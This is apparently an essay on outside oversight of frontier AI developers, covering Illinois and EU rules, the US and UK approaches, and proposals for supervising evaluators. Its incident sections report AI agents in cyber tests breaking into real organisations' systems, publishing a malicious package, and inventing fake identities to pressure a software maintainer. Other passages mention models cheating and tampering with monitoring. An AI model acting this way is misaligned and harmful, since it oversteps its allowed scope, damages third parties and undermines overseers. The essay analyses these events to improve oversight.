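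Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but the developer can redact that version too. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, although it gives officials no clear right to obtain one. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. A similar rule might have helped Byrne's committee in Britain, which got the same reason for everything Anthropic withheld.

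Under Illinois law, a developer commits a violation by breaking its own framework, not by receiving a poor audit, but the audit could give the attorney general evidence for a case. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, 500 times the higher Illinois penalty. Because Illinois punishes developers for breaking their frameworks but sets no minimum for what they must promise, developers have a reason to write vague ones.

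Illinois law covers the internal use of models, which the EU may struggle to reach. Large developers must send the state government summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, normally every three months, and officials must keep them confidential. Nobody outside the company has to check the summaries as they come in, though the annual auditor should notice if the developer failed to send them.

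The Illinois law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Code's drafters worried that the EU's threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, though they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies. The Illinois threshold could instead miss a dangerous model that a developer had trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

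### The federal government

President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which the government can get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. CAISI's testing agreements are also voluntary, and CAISI can't block a release.

The Commerce Department can use export controls to force a developer to withdraw a model, at least in some circumstances. On 12 June, it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice.

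The government's position is legally correct, since no rule requires a developer to get approval before every release. Lawfare's argument is about what a sensible company would do after June. CAISI belongs to the same department that had just forced a competitor's models off the market, so a developer would take a considerable risk by refusing to cooperate. The two interventions haven't established a settled system, but they may be enough to change how companies behave.

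A formal licence might be fairer, because the law would normally tell applicants what they had to prove and how they could appeal. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which test results would lead officials to intervene, or whether officials would treat two companies with the same result alike.

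In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. This is weaker than the Illinois law, because a company that breaks the pledge presumably risks embarrassment and anger from the White House rather than a fine.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has one of the strongest government testing teams, UK AISI, but no dedicated AI statute for it to enforce. The EU Code's drafters held up UK AISI as a model for recruitment and noted that it "does not even have regulation to enforce".

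In its first year, AISI chose to focus on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. But choosing a model doesn't give the institute a right to test it. When Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the institute had no legal power to insist on access. If it tests a model and finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and ministers, but the developer decides whether to act.

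Voluntary testing has worked better than this might suggest. UK AISI has tested more models than most regulators could, and companies have fixed problems it found. Companies may have been more open with the institute because it couldn't punish them. But a company can withdraw just when an independent test would matter most.

### Should governments make outside oversight compulsory?

Compulsory outside assessment was arguably the most contentious measure in drafting the EU Code, according to interface, a European think tank that defended it against industry opposition. In Illinois, the technology lobby fiercely opposed SB 315, although Anthropic and OpenAI didn't join the opposition.

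In *Send them in*, a September 2026 essay, Leicht argues that the US government should empower third-party evaluators and secure their access to AI companies. He thinks AI is advancing faster than officials can follow, and that after the next serious incident they will want to act but have only crude tools. They could impose export controls again, send in an intelligence agency or use emergency powers to demand information. Leicht would rather they could send in evaluators who know what to look for and can report back.

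He wants evaluators to investigate incidents and to work permanently inside the companies. They would oversee the whole company, because many of the worst risks come from decisions staff make about training, long before a model is ready to test.

Leicht gives several reasons for using private evaluators instead of officials:

- The government lacks the expertise, and CAISI is caught up in the politics of the Commerce Department.
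- Several agencies are competing to run AI policy, and expertise built up in one could go to waste if another wins.
- Evaluators already have good relationships with the developers' safety teams, who would stop talking if a government agent joined the conversation.
- Putting officials inside private companies is too intrusive, and a third party keeps some distance between them.

Leicht would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will pass one in time. Meanwhile, the White House could tell companies what it wants, and he expects them to comply to avoid a fight with the administration. The government could later formalise the arrangement through contracts or an industry standards body, and eventually through legislation.

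Some of the best objections to government by phone call come from Leicht's own account. He admits that it is "not precisely constitutional" and that it replaces one concentration of power with another. A president could use it to pressure a company for reasons unrelated to safety, and the company would have no clear way to appeal. Leicht thinks the approach is worth these drawbacks, but they would be serious, particularly as the government already applies its testing framework in secret.

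Leicht's point about relationships also applies to evaluators. If employees would say less around a government agent, they might do the same around an evaluator who can call the White House. Leicht replies that evaluators with official backing can risk being less friendly, and that companies have more influence over evaluators now, while they can still refuse them access. Both points are plausible, but as evaluators become more like inspectors, they lose one of the advantages he thinks they have over inspectors.

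Another objection is that the science isn't ready. UK AISI declined to certify models as safe after its first year, and Cotra doubts that outsiders can yet verify claims about loss of control. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there are no agreed standards for judging whether a model might escape its developer's control. A legal duty could lock in today's weak methods and give the public false confidence in companies that pass.

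There may also be too few evaluators. Leicht describes METR as the closest thing to a complete embedded evaluator and considers most of the others too specialised to do the whole job. If the law requires more audits than good evaluators can carry out, developers will hire less capable ones. Small developers would struggle most with the cost, though Illinois avoids most of that problem by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million.

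These arguments are stronger against requiring a model to pass an outside test than against giving outsiders a right to examine it. An evaluator with guaranteed access can report that the evidence is inconclusive. Access is also more useful when the science is immature, because researchers need evidence from real companies to improve their methods.

Audits in Gujarat were compulsory, but the auditors became more honest only after the researchers changed who chose them, paid them and checked their work. Of the rules adopted so far, Article 92 comes closest to those reforms, since the Commission chooses the experts and can compel access. It also has legal limits, unlike Leicht's phone calls. But the Commission has yet to show that it can find experts who know frontier models well and haven't recently worked for the companies that make them.

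## Who checks the evaluators?

An evaluator with full legal access and no conflicts of interest can still report a wrong result, or understate what a model can do because it tested the model too gently. Thieves can steal the secrets a developer has shared with it. Its tests can harm outsiders, and it can reassure people about risks it never examined.

Developers cause some wrong results. Brundage and colleagues describe faults in developers' interfaces that appear only after hours of testing, and companies that update a model halfway through an evaluation or switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy. An evaluator who doesn't notice the change will publish a score for the wrong model. Weak effort in testing is even harder to detect from the score alone.

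Accurate findings can give false reassurance. An evaluator might correctly report that a company's main product is well controlled, but staff might be using a riskier model internally, or the company might loosen a filter the week after the test. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", which means judging a whole company by one part of it.

### The open connection at Irregular

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. All three involved test environments from Irregular, the security company that also tested Sol.

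Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies that neither had noticed. In one incident, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude had trouble reaching the fictional target, so it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic at first reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

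Both companies were responsible. Irregular built the environment and chose the name, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the overlap to "human oversight". Anthropic accepts that it could have checked the connections and the logs more carefully. It admits in a follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that a company-wide security drive that spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

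Tight deadlines probably contributed. Developers typically give Irregular 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, which leaves little time for anyone to read the logs. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

The problem affected several developers because they used the same evaluator, Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Willison (2026) quotes a later news report that Google had confirmed three such hacks by its Gemini model during a test Irregular ran in May.

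Anthropic and Irregular carried out the first investigations themselves. Irregular didn't say how many incidents there were. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, computer scientist Alan Woodward complained that nothing in Irregular's account was "falsifiable by an outside reader", because it gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the fixes and set no criteria for checking them. Neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had told a regulator.

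Anthropic published much more but had to correct its first account. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, staff found a batch that the original search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it thought the models had been biased towards that belief, and that Mythos 5 in particular had been reckless. Its own pre-release tests had not detected misalignment this severe.

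Preparing for METR's review uncovered the fourth incident. The agreement initially gives METR eight weeks, wide access to transcripts, and permission to discuss confidential matters with staff.

### UK AISI's own incident

Government testers had a similar problem. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

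In this case, UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models. It admits it didn't reconsider this choice quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without breaking the rules. Staff also hadn't told the agents to stay away from real people online.

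The behaviour began on 25 July, but the tests were not monitored as they ran. Staff found out on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic.

UK AISI was therefore largely responsible. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It investigated the incident itself and said it intended to work with METR on an independent review. The Record notes that UK AISI named the models, counted the incidents and gave times, which Irregular had not done.

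### Two break-ins at METR

METR, the chosen reviewer in both cases, disclosed two security incidents of its own in August (METR, 2026). In the March incident, an attacker stole a key to a developer's public models from a researcher's personal server, where a flaw in an AI-written app had silently disabled the login check. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

METR was slow to notice partly because it often runs very large tests. The credits were also free, so METR had no bill to alert it and no natural limit on spending.

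In May, METR accidentally made a database accessible through its public website. The database was supposed to contain nothing about sensitive models, but it held some of their output. METR had taken the faulty service down during a wider attack and then restored it without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found the flaw, and METR paid a reward. Hackers had probed the same service, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or reached private data.

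METR was responsible for both incidents and investigated them with its security consultant, Calif. Before publishing its account, it showed the text to several AI companies and made minor wording changes. The account is unusually frank, but the only outside check METR describes came from a firm it hires.

### Developers as supervisors

For now, developers come closest to supervising private evaluators. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. It then asked every organisation that tests them with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to running tests without internet access by default. The commitments also include confirming beforehand that the environment is sealed and the task has a solution, telling the model what is off limits, and running a monitor that can end the test.

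These are good rules, and Anthropic is entitled to insist on them when its own models could cause the damage. But a company can't credibly judge whether the people testing it are too lenient.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators, want a separate body to supervise auditors. They also want every audit to carry a label, called an AI Assurance Level (AAL), that shows how much confidence the audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very rough.

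| Level | Length | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | Anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Careless safety practices, cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas nobody sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
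| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment, large secret training runs | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and interviews staff to see whether they follow the written policies. AAL-3 auditors could examine anything, and someone other than the company would have to pay them. AAL-4 would be strict enough to verify an agreement between rival countries, such as the US and China.

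In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already perform AAL-1 audits and would be ready for AAL-2 by mid-2026. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027, but only with heavy investment. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's work at Anthropic this autumn partly met AAL-2, since it lasted months and included staff interviews, but METR didn't run the unreleased models itself.

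The labels would be useful because "an outside audit found no problems" can mean very different things. But AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved when Brundage and colleagues wrote, so claims about what each level can detect are still predictions.

They also compared outside assessment at the time with what they wanted it to become, on nine dimensions:

| Dimension | January 2026 | Goal |
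|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent | Standard reports that justify any redactions |
| Access | Mostly what the public gets | What trusted internal engineers get |
| Rigour | A fraction of the best internal teams' effort | At least equal to other safety-critical fields |
| Standardisation | One-off contracts and emerging norms | Clear professional norms |
| Continuous monitoring | Snapshots that may soon be out of date | Ongoing checks, with a lower rating if the system drifts |
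| Scope | Mainly the model's capabilities | The whole organisation |
| Scale | A few developers, voluntarily | Every frontier developer |
| Independence | Evaluators depend on companies' goodwill | Access and funding are secure whatever they find |
| Maturity of the field | A few specialist evaluators | Specialists and generalists who coordinate |

Access and scope have probably improved most since then, thanks to the embedded projects at Anthropic and OpenAI. Independence has changed much less, because in the US and Britain developers still decide which evaluators to let in.

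### An auditor of auditors

The supervisory body would be a nonprofit with legal powers. It would set standards for auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation if they broke the rules. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. A government would approve the body's standards, but the body could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

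Brundage and colleagues worry that a government or the AI industry could capture a body that oversees AI auditors. They suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, and giving many seats to people from outside both AI and auditing. Until a law creates the body, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors, including how often two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

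Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002 through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Because of the consulting, Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design, and its internal incentives favoured keeping the client happy. Later reforms reduced some of these conflicts, but auditors still depend for their income on the companies they audit.

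The evidence on whether supervision improved audits is mixed. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for inattention to detail and for box-ticking that could miss larger problems. According to Brundage and colleagues, audits still have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. The inspections reveal faults that investors might otherwise never have heard about. But they can't show whether audits got better or worse, because a more thorough inspector will find more faults even in better work.

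A fair test would compare similar audits with and without supervision. The experiment in Gujarat came close, but it combined re-checking with other reforms, so we can't attribute all of the improvement in the audits' honesty to supervision. It's reasonable to expect an AI equivalent of the PCAOB to help, but the PCAOB's record is weak evidence that it would.

Supervisors also need their own experts. American aviation regulators delegated so much work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. An AI supervisor that couldn't follow the technical arguments would end up accepting whatever evaluators told it.

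### Nothing settled to audit against

The biggest difference from finance is that AI evaluators have no settled equivalent of the published accounting rules that auditors use to check a company's accounts. Most AI risk-management standards predate frontier models and deal with narrower systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), and the technology is changing too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form.

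Evaluators outside frontier AI have the same problem. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that "a hundred percent of the time" she has to help clients define what "good" means.

Without a standard, an inspector can check whether an evaluator followed its own method but often can't tell whether it got the right answer. For example, an inspector could confirm that METR applied its usual rule to the runs in which Sol cheated, but there is no standard for judging whether that rule is right. A supervisor would have to either choose a rule itself, and risk locking in a bad one, or check only whether evaluators followed their own methods.

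A financial audit also covers a fixed period, whereas a developer can change a model's tools or filters at any time. There is no agreement on how large a change must be to invalidate an evaluator's earlier conclusion.

The analogy works better for security. Auditors have long checked ordinary computer systems, and nobody seriously disputes the main lessons of the 2026 incidents, such as the need to test whether a sealed environment is really sealed. A supervisor could enforce rules like that now, even though researchers still disagree about how to measure scheming.

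### Other checks, and the shortage of people to do them

Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. If there were 300, and a new supervisor meant to improve their work hired 30 of them as inspectors, there would be a tenth fewer people left to do the evaluations.

Accreditation would at least help customers choose. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, told Fathom that he would build an accreditation system first, because clients can't tell who is able to do the work. Brundage and colleagues propose basic and specialist certificates, and extra training for academics, including graduate students. That could eventually ease the shortage, though at first existing experts would have to write the exams and assess the candidates. Certificates also have limits, since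 METR has a SOC 2 Type I certificate for its security controls, but the March theft began on a researcher's personal server.

Licensing is stricter, because an evaluator without a licence couldn't do the work. Fathom, a nonprofit, proposes licensed private verifiers. Brundage and colleagues describe a related idea, in which governments set a risk limit for companies and private bodies find efficient ways to meet it. This leaves the value judgement to people who answer to the public. But someone still has to measure whether a company is below the limit, and nobody can yet do that reliably for loss of control. Licensing could also make the shortage worse. If only two or three evaluators qualified, most developers would depend on the same ones, and a single mistake could affect them all, as one did at Irregular.

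Liability needs few inspectors because the threat of a lawsuit gives evaluators a reason to be careful. But it is still mostly unclear who would pay if a system passed an evaluation and then caused harm. A small nonprofit couldn't cover the cost of a catastrophe, so it might refuse to test the most dangerous models, which most need an outside check. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest legal protection for evaluators who follow best practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue. Punishing an auditor too heavily can also put it out of business. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a criminal conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned, which left four large accounting firms instead of five. Losing an evaluator would matter more in AI, which has far fewer of them.

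The most direct way to check a result is to have a second evaluator replicate it, but that takes a lot of skilled time. Repeating every audit would double the work. Repeating a random tenth would add only about 10%, and evaluators would still have a reason to be careful if they didn't know which audits were in the sample. The repeat audits would also show how often competent teams disagree.

Publishing methods uses the least specialist time, because academics and rival evaluators can look for mistakes without joining the project. Evaluators can't publish everything, since developers might train their models on the questions, and some biology questions are dangerous to release. But an evaluator could usually publish its scoring rules and set-up. It could also register its plan in advance, so readers would know if it changed what counted as success after seeing the results.

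Because few people test frontier models, publishing methods and replicating evaluations at random look like better first steps than licensing. Security accreditation could also come soon, because it can also draw on ordinary security auditors. METR's work would be a good choice to replicate first, since Anthropic and UK AISI both turned to METR after their own incidents.
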